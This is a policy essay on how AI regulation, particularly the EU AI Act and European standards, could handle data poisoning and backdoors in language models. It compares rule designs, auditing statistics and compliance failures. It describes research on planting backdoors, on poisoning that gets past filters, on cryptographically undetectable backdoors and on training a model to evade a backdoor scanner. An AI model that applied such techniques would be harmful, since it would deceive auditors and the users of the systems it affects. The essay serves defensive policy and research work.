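A rule could set both limits, which would forbid both cases in the table. The right numbers would still depend on what the attacker wanted. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 250 documents had no effect in any run, at any model size, and 2,500 produced the command for only 1.4% of requests in the largest model. The rule would also need to specify what the percentage is measured against. The 2% in the experiment by Sanderson and colleagues was 2% of the refusals, or about 0.4% of the whole fine-tuning set.

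Enforcing either limit would also require someone to count the poisoned examples, and an inspector who could recognise them would remove them. The filters in the main Phantom Transfer tests detected fewer than 6% of the poisoned examples. In practice, the limit would apply only to poison that a filter already catches.

### What a prescribed measure is worth

Filters and clean preference training are still worth requiring despite these failures, because many attackers will use old or simple methods. Filters caught every example in an older kind of attack, and clean preference training neutralised a simple backdoor in fine-tuning. The danger is treating either measure as proof of safety. If the filter came from a harmonised standard, the applicant-screening company would get the presumption of conformity even if the filter had missed nearly all the poison. The draft European standard could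 partly avoid this problem because it adds tests to its list of measures.

A property requirement would have given the company a reason to try paraphrasing the data, questioning the finished model or examining the changes in its weights, although it would not have provided a better filter. If none of those worked, the company might be in breach through no fault of its own, unless the rule required only appropriate measures, as the AI Act does.

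It is unclear how far the experiments apply to the largest commercial models. The October study tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion. The October attack became more effective with size, and Phantom Transfer affected more targets in larger versions of Gemma 3, which suggests that bigger models may be more vulnerable. But large developers also do far more training after pretraining. The October study's reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survived realistic later training. Model size is less of a concern for Phantom Transfer, which worked on GPT-4.1, a commercial model.

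The artificial targets may matter more. An attacker who wanted to corrupt hiring software would try to make it rank certain applicants higher, which is very different from making it name a favourite leader, produce gibberish or repeat one fixed command. The October researchers say they have not shown that an attacker could plant a command that adapts to the user's system, or subtle flaws tailored to each program a coding agent edits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) comes somewhat closer to realistic harm. Its experiments used subliminal learning to pass on a backdoor and a tendency to hack when the model works as an agent, but the results depended heavily on the exact setup.

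## How quickly each form of rule can be brought up to date

Regulators can amend a list that omits an attack, or drop a required filter that fails to stop one. Until they do, companies can comply with the old rule and remain vulnerable to the attack. The delay is easiest to measure from the month researchers publish the attack. A catalogue such as NIST's may add it later, then a technical standard may cover it, and eventually someone may be legally required to address it. Criminals sometimes find an attack before researchers do, so the actual delay can be longer.

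### From a paper to a duty

Carlini and colleagues published the expired-domain attack and frontrunning in February 2023, along with cheap defences. On 22 May 2025, American security agencies and their foreign partners released joint guidance on protecting AI data, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency. The guidance itself, the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), treats each technique under its own heading and credits "2023 investigations by various industry professionals". The lag was therefore:

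February 2023 to May 2025 = 27 months

Someone who trusts only reviewed research might count the lag from May 2024, when Carlini and colleagues presented the paper at a leading security conference. That shortens the lag to a year, but attackers could read the paper as soon as it was released.

The agencies did not need to wait for a remedy, because their main advice on expired domains, to use checksums, matches what the paper had already proposed. Their guidance also created no duty, as CISA only encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

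Some of the advice soon needed updating. The NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, if there are few of them, so that the model forgets them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues showed that this fails against some backdoors. Adding clean data does weaken Phantom Transfer, so the advice is incomplete rather than wrong. An agency can correct its guidance by posting a new version, but a legal duty to add clean data would have stayed in force until somebody amended it.

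The table compares these dates with those of the European rules.

| Event | Date | Months after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues publish both techniques | February 2023 | 0 |
| NIST's catalogue includes the expired-domain attack | March 2025 at the latest | 25 |
| The NSA and its partners name both techniques | May 2025 | 27 |
| ETSI adopts its standard, which names data poisoning but neither technique | December 2025 | 34 |
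| CEN-CENELEC's forecast date for publishing prEN 18282 | January 2027 | 47 |
| The AI Act's duties on data poisoning start to apply | December 2027 | 58 |

The last row makes the Act's list look slower than it is. "Data poisoning" covers both techniques, so the list needed no additions, and the remaining delay comes from bringing the Act into force. An attack published in 2028 will fall under the Act at once if it fits a named family or the general duty, at least for the sensitive uses in Annex III. A rule that named individual techniques would need an amendment each time, and even a non-binding document took 27 months to produce. This is only one, famous case, and obscure attacks may wait longer or never get an entry anywhere.

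### Two standards, two speeds

ETSI moved fairly quickly. It published its text as a technical specification in April 2025, began a three-month approval procedure in September and adopted the text as a European Standard on 8 December. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The whole process took 17 months, but ETSI was working from existing British documents. Hundreds of organisations and government departments had already commented on those documents, according to *A world first* (2026), an article in ETSI's magazine.

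ETSI's reference to the 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue was already a month out of date when the specification came out. That does little harm because the reference is optional, but a duty to prevent "the attacks in the 2023 edition" would have been out of date from the start.

Other parts of the standard should go out of date more slowly. Organisations must review and update their staff training, for instance when substantial new threats emerge. ETSI also recommends that developers record the address of each web page they scrape and when they scraped it, so they can later check whether a newly reported poisoning attack reached their data. After reading the paper by Carlini and colleagues in 2023, a company with such records could have looked for pictures it had downloaded after a domain changed hands.

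The harmonised standard has taken much longer. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards organisations missed that deadline and then a revised one in August 2025. For prEN 18282, the standard on cybersecurity, the dates are:

- **November 2024:** the German project for the CEN-CENELEC standard begins, 18 months after the Commission's request.
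- **7 May 2026:** the draft enters the enquiry stage, in which national members comment and vote. The CEN-CENELEC draft is open for public comment in Germany until 15 July.
- **October 2026:** the standard is still under development.
- **12 January 2027:** the forecast publication date, 44 months after the request.

After the standard is published, the EU still has to cite it in its Official Journal. A related standard on quality management is finished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed it as published in July 2026, while the European Parliament gives the date as October.

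In October 2025, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed up their work and make the key AI standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, the organisations can skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version.

The shortcut gets a first edition out sooner but postpones corrections. If prEN 18282 takes it, and a researcher wrote in July 2026 to point out that Phantom Transfer had got past every filter in its main tests, the committee could agree and still leave the first edition unchanged. However, CEN and CENELEC promise that work on the next version will start immediately after publication.

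In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the EU's standard-setting system that would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The changes include setting clearer deadlines and letting companies use interim drafts to support their claims of conformity. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree. Even at four years, a standard begun in the month Carlini and colleagues published their paper would not be finished until February 2027.

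### What detail costs

Frequent rewriting also costs money, and the legal economist Louis Kaplow explained in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) when that cost is worthwhile. A lawmaker can decide in advance what people must do, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or forbid "excessive" speed and leave a court to decide afterwards what that means. Kaplow calls the general version a "standard", but "general duty" is clearer here because it avoids confusion with technical standards like ETSI's.

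The detailed rule takes more work to write than the general duty because somebody has to study the subject first. It saves work later, since under the general duty every driver has to guess what a court would accept and every court has to work out the answer. The detailed rule is therefore worth writing when the same situation comes up often.

Suppose a detailed rule on data poisoning costs 100 to write and 1 to apply in each case, while a general duty costs 10 to write and 4 per case. The two cost the same over *n* cases when:

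100 + *n* = 10 + 4*n*, so *n* = 30

The general duty is cheaper for fewer than 30 cases and the detailed rule for more. If a new attack forces the regulator to rewrite the rule from scratch, that costs another 100. The rule saves 3 per case, so recovering that cost takes about 33 more cases. With four rewrites in ten years, the detailed rule is cheaper only after about 163 cases.

These invented figures leave out the harm attackers do while the rule is out of date. If a neglected attack causes damage worth 2 a month, a 27-month wait adds 54 to the cost of each rewrite, and each rewrite then needs about 51 cases instead of 33. This calculation favors the general duty because it assumes companies under that duty would deal with the new attack immediately.

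A "case" includes every company that has to work out what to do, whether or not it ends up in court. If thousands of small firms sell software for screening job applicants, a detailed rule could be worth rewriting every year. Few companies train the most advanced models, and those companies differ widely, so a detailed rule for them is less likely to be worth the effort.

Kaplow's argument is about how detailed a rule is, not whether it names attacks or properties. A rule that just names "data poisoning" rarely needs rewriting but leaves a lot to decide in each case. The hypothetical property requirement for road signs specifies 500 planted photographs and a 1% limit on misread stop signs, and somebody would have to revise those numbers as attackers became more capable.

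### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that policymakers start regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, mainly through high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Regulators and third parties should closely watch how developers comply, while governments urgently build up their regulators' expertise. The approach would probably become more rule-based over time, though some requirements could be specific from the start.

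Schuett and colleagues base this on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Frontier developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- The developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
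- Frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

They accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions might reasonably want more rules.

The joint guidance of May 2025 gives some idea of how regulators could sort mature practices from immature ones. The NSA and its partners give precise instructions on checksums, where a good method exists. They conclude that it is "impractical to prescribe precise methods" for filtering malicious material out of data from across the web, and settle for best efforts. The results of Phantom Transfer, nine months later, suggest they were right. A regulator who followed Schuett and colleagues might therefore write a rule on checksums now and keep filtering as a principle.

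The assumptions fit frontier laboratories much better than they fit most companies covered by the AI Act's high-risk duties. A ten-person company that screens job applicants will not invent new defences against poisoning, and it may struggle to pay a lawyer to explain what "resilient" means. If the rules start with principles, such a company could spend years doing too little or spending money on the wrong things.

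Regulators would also have to judge companies' methods before acquiring the expertise to do so. Judging a method may well be easier than designing one, as Schuett and colleagues assume, but it still takes skilled staff, and some analysts doubted that the American pipeline regulator had such staff. Principles will also become rules only if somebody notices that a practice has matured and then writes the rule, which could take as long as the European standards have.

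### Does a general duty only move the delay?

A sceptic could argue that a general duty may be no quicker in practice than a list of named attacks. The duty may cover an attack from the day researchers publish it, but companies will not know how to respond until somebody decides what the duty requires, and that could take as long as amending the list.

The AI Act's history supports this objection. Article 15(5) sets a general duty that companies could in principle meet without a technical standard. Yet the EU postponed the high-risk duties, by 16 months for the sensitive uses in Annex III, citing the late standards as one reason. Lawmakers evidently doubted that companies could comply using the general wording alone.

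The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is another example. Its Commitment 8 requires companies, in general terms, to define who is responsible for managing serious risks, give those people enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture. Fifteen months later, in October 2026, the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment. The report examines the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities.

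But during those 15 months, companies that had signed the code still had to make a reasonable attempt at Commitment 8, even without the checklist. Under a general duty, a company takes a risk by ignoring an attack that it could lawfully ignore under a closed list until somebody added it.

How much that helps depends on whether a defence exists. Suppose Article 15(5) had already applied in 2023. A company that read about expired domains could have started using checksums within weeks. A company that did nothing and trained on poisoned images would have found it hard to argue that its measures were "appropriate" when a cheap defence was public, and officials would not have needed 27 months to settle the matter.

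The objection is stronger in the case of Phantom Transfer, because Draganov and colleagues found no defence that worked reliably. Nobody could have told a company which measures the law required. Regulators in different countries might have disagreed, and a company might have learned what was required only when it was fined. A detailed rule would not have solved this, because its drafters would not have known which measures to require either.

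A harmonised standard could bring the delay back. If the first edition of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's draft, overlooks an attack, companies that follow the standard may not have to address that attack until the second edition. The draft has a heading on the "evolution of threats", but it is in an annex of explanatory guidance, which imposes no requirements.

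## Checking a requirement that names attacks

A rule that names individual attacks goes out of date faster than a general duty, so much of the case for it depends on whether it is easier to check. Its supporters can argue that once a rule names an attack, someone can write a test for it. Any competent auditor can then repeat the test, and a regulator can compare companies' results. That is much harder with a duty to be "resilient", because each auditor must first decide what resilience means.

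### Writing the test down

A requirement is easy to test when it names a narrow attack. If a rule names the expired-domain attack, an auditor can pick some files from the training set, recalculate their checksums and see whether they match the published ones. Two auditors who check the same files will get the same answer.

The AI Act's term, "data poisoning", leaves much more to be decided. The auditor could test whether the finished model already contains a backdoor, by giving it inputs and watching what it does. Or the auditor could test whether the company's training pipeline would stop an attacker, by adding poisoned examples to the data and training a model on them. Retraining a large model is expensive, so the auditor would probably use a small one, and the result could depend on chance, because repeated runs of the same training recipe can give very different attack success rates.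 Somebody also has to choose the trigger, the amount of poison and the pass mark. In Europe, much of this falls to the drafters of prEN 18282.

People can make these choices and get a usable test. TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, produced benchmark datasets that other researchers now use. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme's testers generated clean and poisoned datasets for each round, evaluated the teams' entries and ran a public leaderboard. But the leaderboard ranks detectors by how well they find backdoors that the testers planted. If a company runs the winning detector on its own model and finds nothing, that is weaker evidence that the model is clean than the detector's score would imply, because a real attacker may have planted a different kind of backdoor. The report stresses "defense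 redundancy", or having more than one defence.

### Comparing the results

Attack success rates are not always comparable, even though they are all percentages. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons" or on poor measurements. Their main example is jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules, but backdoor tests have the same problem. Two companies could report the same rate for very different models if one gave each attack a single attempt and the other counted an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts worked.

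Auditors can differ widely even when they work from the same list. The payment-card industry provides good evidence. Shops that take cards must follow the industry's Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Most online shops show that they comply by filling in a questionnaire and paying a commercial service to scan their website for flaws. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built a fake online shop with 35 flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They ordered scans from six services, then fixed only what each service required until it certified the shop.

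| Scanning service | Approved by the industry's council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (same scanning system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

The council's guidelines name the flaws to look for. One is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website form. The researchers planted two examples, and all six services missed both. The services had evidently tried, because each scan sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. One service also reported an injection flaw that did not exist, and the researchers had to change working code to get its certificate. The most expensive service, at $2,995 a year, found fewer flaws than one that cost $2,190.

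An auditor who is given a named attack knows what to look for but may still miss it. A regulator could reduce the problem by testing auditors on systems with known flaws, as Rahaman and colleagues did. The council already does something similar before it approves a scanning service, but the approved services still varied.

### What a pass shows

Suppose that the test is well designed and the auditor is good. The auditor shows the road-sign company's model 3,000 photographs of stop signs, and it reads every one correctly. This doesn't prove that the model never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^3,000. The auditor can work out how high *p* would have to be for such a clean result to happen only 5% of the time:

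(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a model that failed more often than that would probably have failed at least once in the test. The bound may still be too high, since cars that pass a million stop signs a day could misread 1,000 of them at that rate. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million photographs without a failure.

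The calculation also assumes that the company reports every attempt. A model that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the test. If the company can keep retaking it with new photographs and submit only the best result, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

More importantly, the 0.1% applies only to inputs like those in the test. If none of the 3,000 photographs contains the yellow square, a model with the backdoor performs as well on them as a clean model would, so both are equally likely to pass. Passing therefore gives the auditor no reason to think that the model is clean, and neither would passing a test with three million photographs that lack the square.

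The auditor could add marks to the signs. With 100 kinds of mark, 30 photographs of each and no failures, the upper bound for any one mark is:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The test now covers more possible triggers but shows less about each. It still shows nothing about a mark the auditor didn't think of, and the attacker chooses the mark.

The odds of finding a trigger by testing are worse for language models. If the trigger is one word from a vocabulary of 50,000, a test that tries 3,000 different words has a 6% chance of including it, and a tester with enough time could try them all. If the trigger is a two-word phrase, there are 2.5 billion possibilities, and a test of 3,000 has about one chance in 800,000 of finding it. Real triggers can also be whole sentences or styles of writing.

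A certificate should therefore describe the inputs that the auditor tried. "No misreadings in 3,000 photographs of stop signs with these 100 marks" is useful to a customer. A customer who reads only "Tested for backdoors" may assume far more than the test can support.

### Attackers who have read the test

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately and can read a published standard. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, measured how much difference this makes. They studied five filters, each set to discard the most unusual 5% of training examples in each class. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters. An auditor who tested with only those attacks would have passed all five filters.

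The researchers then designed attacks to evade the filters. Each example is a list of numbers, such as word counts, so a computer can measure the distance between any two. One filter discards any example far from its nearest neighbours. It removes a single strange email but keeps several that closely resemble each other, because they are all near neighbours. Another filter discards examples too far from the average for their class. A few poisoned examples barely move that average, so the attacker can predict where the limit will be and search for the most damaging examples within it.

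With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five filters the defender used.

The attacker had big advantages in these experiments, including knowledge of the clean training data, the training method and the test questions. The models were also much simpler than today's language models. The researchers' attack had almost no effect on a set of images of handwritten ones and sevens. Earlier work had proved that no attack with so little poison could do much damage there if the defender combined two of the filters. Another filter, which discards examples that the trained model fits badly, worked much better when the attacker had guessed wrong about the training method. Secrecy about training therefore helps somewhat, but a public standard that prescribed a filter and its settings would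 remove some of that secrecy. The basic pattern has recurred in language models, where filters that caught older attacks missed Phantom Transfer.

A fixed set of attacks cannot measure how well a system resists an attacker who has read the set. The company can tune its filter to catch those attacks, and the attacker can use others. Regulators could keep the test secret and renew it often, as some examiners do with question banks. That would stop companies from tuning their filters to the exact test examples, but new examples of an old kind of attack would still not test the filter against a new kind.

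A better approach would fix the method for finding attacks and let the attacks vary. The attacks by Koh and colleagues search for harmful examples that satisfy the filters' limits. An auditor could run the same search against each company's filter, which would make the test repeatable and adaptive. But the result would depend on how good the search was. On the spam data, a basic version of one attack never pushed the error rate above 10%, while three improved attacks reached between 18% and 24%. One of the three needed 27 seconds to reach 17%, and another needed almost five hours. An auditor with the basic version, or little time, could approve a filter that a better-equipped attacker would beat.

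A human red team can adapt further, because it can abandon a method that isn't working and invent another. But two red teams will not try the same things, so their results are harder to compare. A regulator who wants a realistic attacker has to accept a less repeatable test, and could reasonably ask for both kinds of test.

### Bad lists and weak enforcement

Auditors certified the American retailer Target as meeting PCI DSS in September 2013. Two months later, a breach exposed about 40 million payment cards. Either the standard left something out, or Target wasn't following it and the auditors didn't notice. The breach alone doesn't show which, and the two problems have different remedies. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) note in *Above and Beyond* that security compliance programmes have both problems.

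*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined PCI DSS and two other American standards, one for tax records and one for the electricity grid, and found 148 problems that could arise even if organisations followed every line perfectly. Some requirements named things too narrowly. PCI DSS restricted "CGI scripts", an old kind of web program, from reaching card data, although other programs could reach it too. Its section on malicious software relied on antivirus programs alone. The tax standard required people to change their passwords regularly, which can lead them to write passwords down. Almost half of the tax standard's problems were in a section copied from a NIST document that NIST had since updated twice.

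Two clauses in PCI DSS gave companies a reason to have less security. They required extra checks only of companies that had installed particular protections, so a company could avoid the risk of failing those checks by not installing the protections.

Four experts who work with the standards reviewed 49 of the problems, prioritising the most serious. They confirmed 36 from experience, considered ten plausible and rejected three. The evidence was weakest for the grid standard, where the expert confirmed only one of nine. The experts pointed out that many organisations have extra defences that make up for the gaps. The findings therefore show that a company can follow a list perfectly and remain exposed, but not that it would be safer without one. All four experts had seen auditors work through these documents line by line, which makes the gaps matter more.

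Rahaman and colleagues also found problems with enforcement that better lists would not have solved. All six scanning services noticed that the fake shop's database was open to the internet. The council's guidelines treat this as an automatic failure, but only two of the services did. Shops choose and pay their scanning services, so lenient services may attract customers, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

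They also ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. They assumed that most of the sites had passed an official scan, because banks require one, but could not confirm this. Much of the total also comes from one flaw. Pages on 760 of the sites loaded outside code without checking whether anyone had altered it.

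### A simple rule that nobody checked

The clearest failure of enforcement comes from the US Department of Defense (DoD). Since 2016 it has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to follow a NIST list of security measures. One is multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Dempsey (2023) reports in *Enforcement of Cybersecurity Regulations* that the contractors certified that they complied or promised that they would.

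Inspectors later looked at ten contractors and checked the security measures at nine of them. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) reports that seven did not enforce multifactor authentication, but its detailed account describes some gap at all nine. One contractor's system administrator said that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses. Another contractor thought its building was secure enough not to need it. The DoD offices that awarded the contracts had no process for verifying the contractors' security measures.

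The inspectors' sample of contractors can't be used to estimate results for all 12,075 in the group it was drawn from. But in a 2022 survey that Dempsey cites, only one in five contractors had any form of multifactor authentication. A second audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), found similar problems at universities and research firms. By then the DoD had a new rule on assessing contractors, but the audit warned that problems under existing contracts could go unnoticed because the rule did not apply to them.

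The 2019 audit found failures of enforcement, but it also led to a dispute about what the list should contain. The inspectors criticised weak passwords and asked the DoD to require at least 15 characters. A senior official objected that federal rules did not allow the DoD to add that requirement.

A rule that is easy to check improves security only if somebody is assigned to check it. Multifactor authentication is among the easiest security measures to verify. One contractor turned it on during the audit and sent the inspectors a screenshot of the settings. Yet the requirement had been in contracts for years without anyone checking.

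An outside assessment isn't always enough. A 2011 order from the US Federal Trade Commission required Twitter to have its security independently assessed every two years. Dempsey notes that the report for 2019 to 2021 found Twitter's controls were working well enough, although the company had a major breach in 2020. Twitter's former head of security later alleged that more than half of its roughly 8,000 employees had privileged access to its live systems and sensitive user data.

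These cases matter for the AI Act because developers of most Annex III systems will assess themselves, much as the defence contractors did. Naming the measure did help once inspectors arrived, because they could say exactly what was missing and the contractor with the secure building could not claim that its locks were a substitute. That contractor might have won the argument if the rule had only required "adequate" security.

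Dempsey thinks self-certification can work when complaints reach the regulator. American carmakers certify their own cars, but in 2019 the car-safety regulator received 75,267 consumer complaints, and its review of them led to 966 recalls. A driver can usually tell that the brakes have failed, but a job applicant ranked too low by poisoned software sees only an ordinary rejection and has no reason to complain about a backdoor.

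## Checking a requirement that names a property

A property requirement can cover attacks that nobody had thought of when it was written, but someone still has to check whether a system has the property. Dempsey doubts that this is always possible for security. For example, one of the US government's cybersecurity goals is to protect organisations from automated attacks on their login details. He points out that an organisation appears to be meeting that goal until an attack succeeds, which shows that it wasn't. He compares this to fire codes that set a level of performance for a building. The regulator has to predict how the building will behave in a fire, and can get good evidence only after it has burned.

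Late evidence can also lead to bad enforcement. Dempsey cites two British commentators who warned in 2007 that outcome-based rules may produce "spasms of overzealous enforcement" after an incident. He adds that investigations after a breach can focus on the one mistake the attackers exploited rather than on whether the company's security was reasonable overall. A careless company may never be investigated if nobody attacks it.

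The objection is much weaker for some properties than for others. Anyone with a question bank can measure whether a model meets the 90% pass mark in China's standard, without waiting for a failure. It is much harder to check that a model has no backdoor.

### A claim about every input

The 90% pass mark concerns an average, which a random sample can estimate. "This model has no backdoor" is a claim about every input the model could ever receive. One bad input disproves it, but no number of good ones proves it. Suppose the trigger is a passphrase of ten lower-case letters. The number of possibilities is:

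26^10 = 141,167,095,653,376, or about 141 trillion

A tester who tried 1,000 ten-letter strings a second would need almost 4,500 years to try them all, and an attacker could make the job 26 times longer by adding one letter.

Real backdoors are often easier to find than this suggests. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger can also set off the hidden behaviour, and that in some models a single fragment was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes tests in which quite different words worked too. A tester may therefore only need to find something close to the trigger. But an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses, or use cryptography to build a trigger that nobody else can find.

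### The undetectable backdoor

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can sometimes hide a backdoor from any inspector with realistic computing power. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on applications it kept back and finds it as accurate as promised. But the firm has a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The firm can then sell this service to applicants.

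They give two main constructions, each of which assumes a different kind of inspector. The first works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, but assumes the inspector can only submit inputs and read the answers. It uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody without the secret key can forge one. The firm adds a small piece of network that reads one part of each loan application as a message and another part as its signature, and reverses the decision if the signature is valid.

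The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the doctored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on that assumption. Even an inspector who has seen several doctored applications cannot make a new one.

An inspector with the weights might still notice the piece that checks signatures, because the researchers make no effort to hide it. Their second construction deals with that inspector, who sees all the weights and the training data. It covers a much simpler kind of model, with a single hidden layer of random numbers that training never changes:

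decision = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

Here *x* is the loan application as a list of numbers. The trainer draws each *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the *g*ᵢ in a slightly different way that depends on a secret list of numbers. Adding that list to an application moves every cosine wave along by about half a cycle, and half a cycle reverses a cosine:

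cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*)

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the decision reverses. The trainer can use exactly the data and algorithm the bank specified and tamper only with the random number generator. Telling the doctored random numbers from genuine ones would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers consider too hard even for quantum computers. A variant for another simple type of network relies on a different hard problem, finding a faint pattern in random data.

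Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, weaken this result by showing that people without the key can manipulate the lattice-based model at least as well as the key holder can, so the backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no special power. They also prove a stronger theorem for some deeper networks, where the trainer can take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost identical. Nobody else can do this in a realistic time. Even unlimited computing power would not reliably expose the tampering, because untampered models of this kind contain such pairs too. The theorem requires that the first layer consist of random numbers that training doesn't change, and that the later layers stretch or squeeze the differences between inputs only within limits.

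### What this means for ordinary language models

None of these theorems shows that an ordinary language model can hide a backdoor from an inspector who has its weights. Developers train the layers of such models, including the first. Goldwasser and colleagues present their second construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether it would survive further training. Other theorists have extended the idea to language models with a technique that scrambles a program so that its code reveals nothing useful. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the technique is far from practical, and even models without a backdoor would need scrambled programs inside them.

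The first construction is more worrying for regulators because it applies to any classifier. A language model that accepts or rejects job applicants is a classifier, so an auditor who can only send it applications cannot rule out a backdoor that its developer planted. Further training by the customer may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that the standard training method leaves its weights unchanged.

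Outsiders who can only poison the training data have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who teach a model a rule for when to misbehave only through the labels on poisoned examples. If those examples can teach the rule to the victim's model, they can also teach it to an inspector's model, so the attacker can't hide the rule from the inspector by making it harder to learn.

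Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacked models applied it correctly to 86% to 94% of new inputs, and the inspector's models recognised it 85% to 93% of the time. When Kaneko based the rule on a hard cryptographic problem, both groups of models did no better than guessing.

A large limitation is that the inspector needs about as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and these don't come with the weights. Kaneko got some by running an existing search tool on the attacked model. The tool worked fairly well when the trigger was a combination of up to eight pieces of text, but mostly failed at ten. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, as in the Lazarus attack.

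### How well scanners work

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, looks for backdoor triggers in models whose weights are available. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned data, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then scores recurring phrases by two main signs. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output unusually predictable. The scanner produces a ranked list of candidate triggers, and it needs no extra training or prior knowledge of the backdoor.

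Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Its announcement describes the false-positive rate as low but gives no figures. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites figures for a method that matches the scanner's description. That method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms.

The 88% figure applies to the kind of backdoor tested. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response and has more difficulty with open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for insecure code, the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

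The scanner may find little evidence of subtler triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. The researchers sampled 512 pieces of text from the model. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, but the later steps can't score a phrase that the first step doesn't produce.

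Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original it was fine-tuned from, without running the suspect model. It uses a few clean fine-tuned models to learn which changes are normal, then ranks every word fragment in the vocabulary by how unusually the changed weights respond to it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked fragment was part of the real trigger. The models were tiny by current standards, with about 350 million parameters each. Khilar also cites a different weight-based detector whose score, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5, fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

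Khilar then attacked the method. In one test, the attacker added the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty, so the model learned the backdoor while keeping that score low. The method failed on all eight models trained this way, and the backdoor still worked in every one. Scanners therefore need two error rates, one for attackers who don't know the scanner and one for those who do.

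### Looking for a hidden aim

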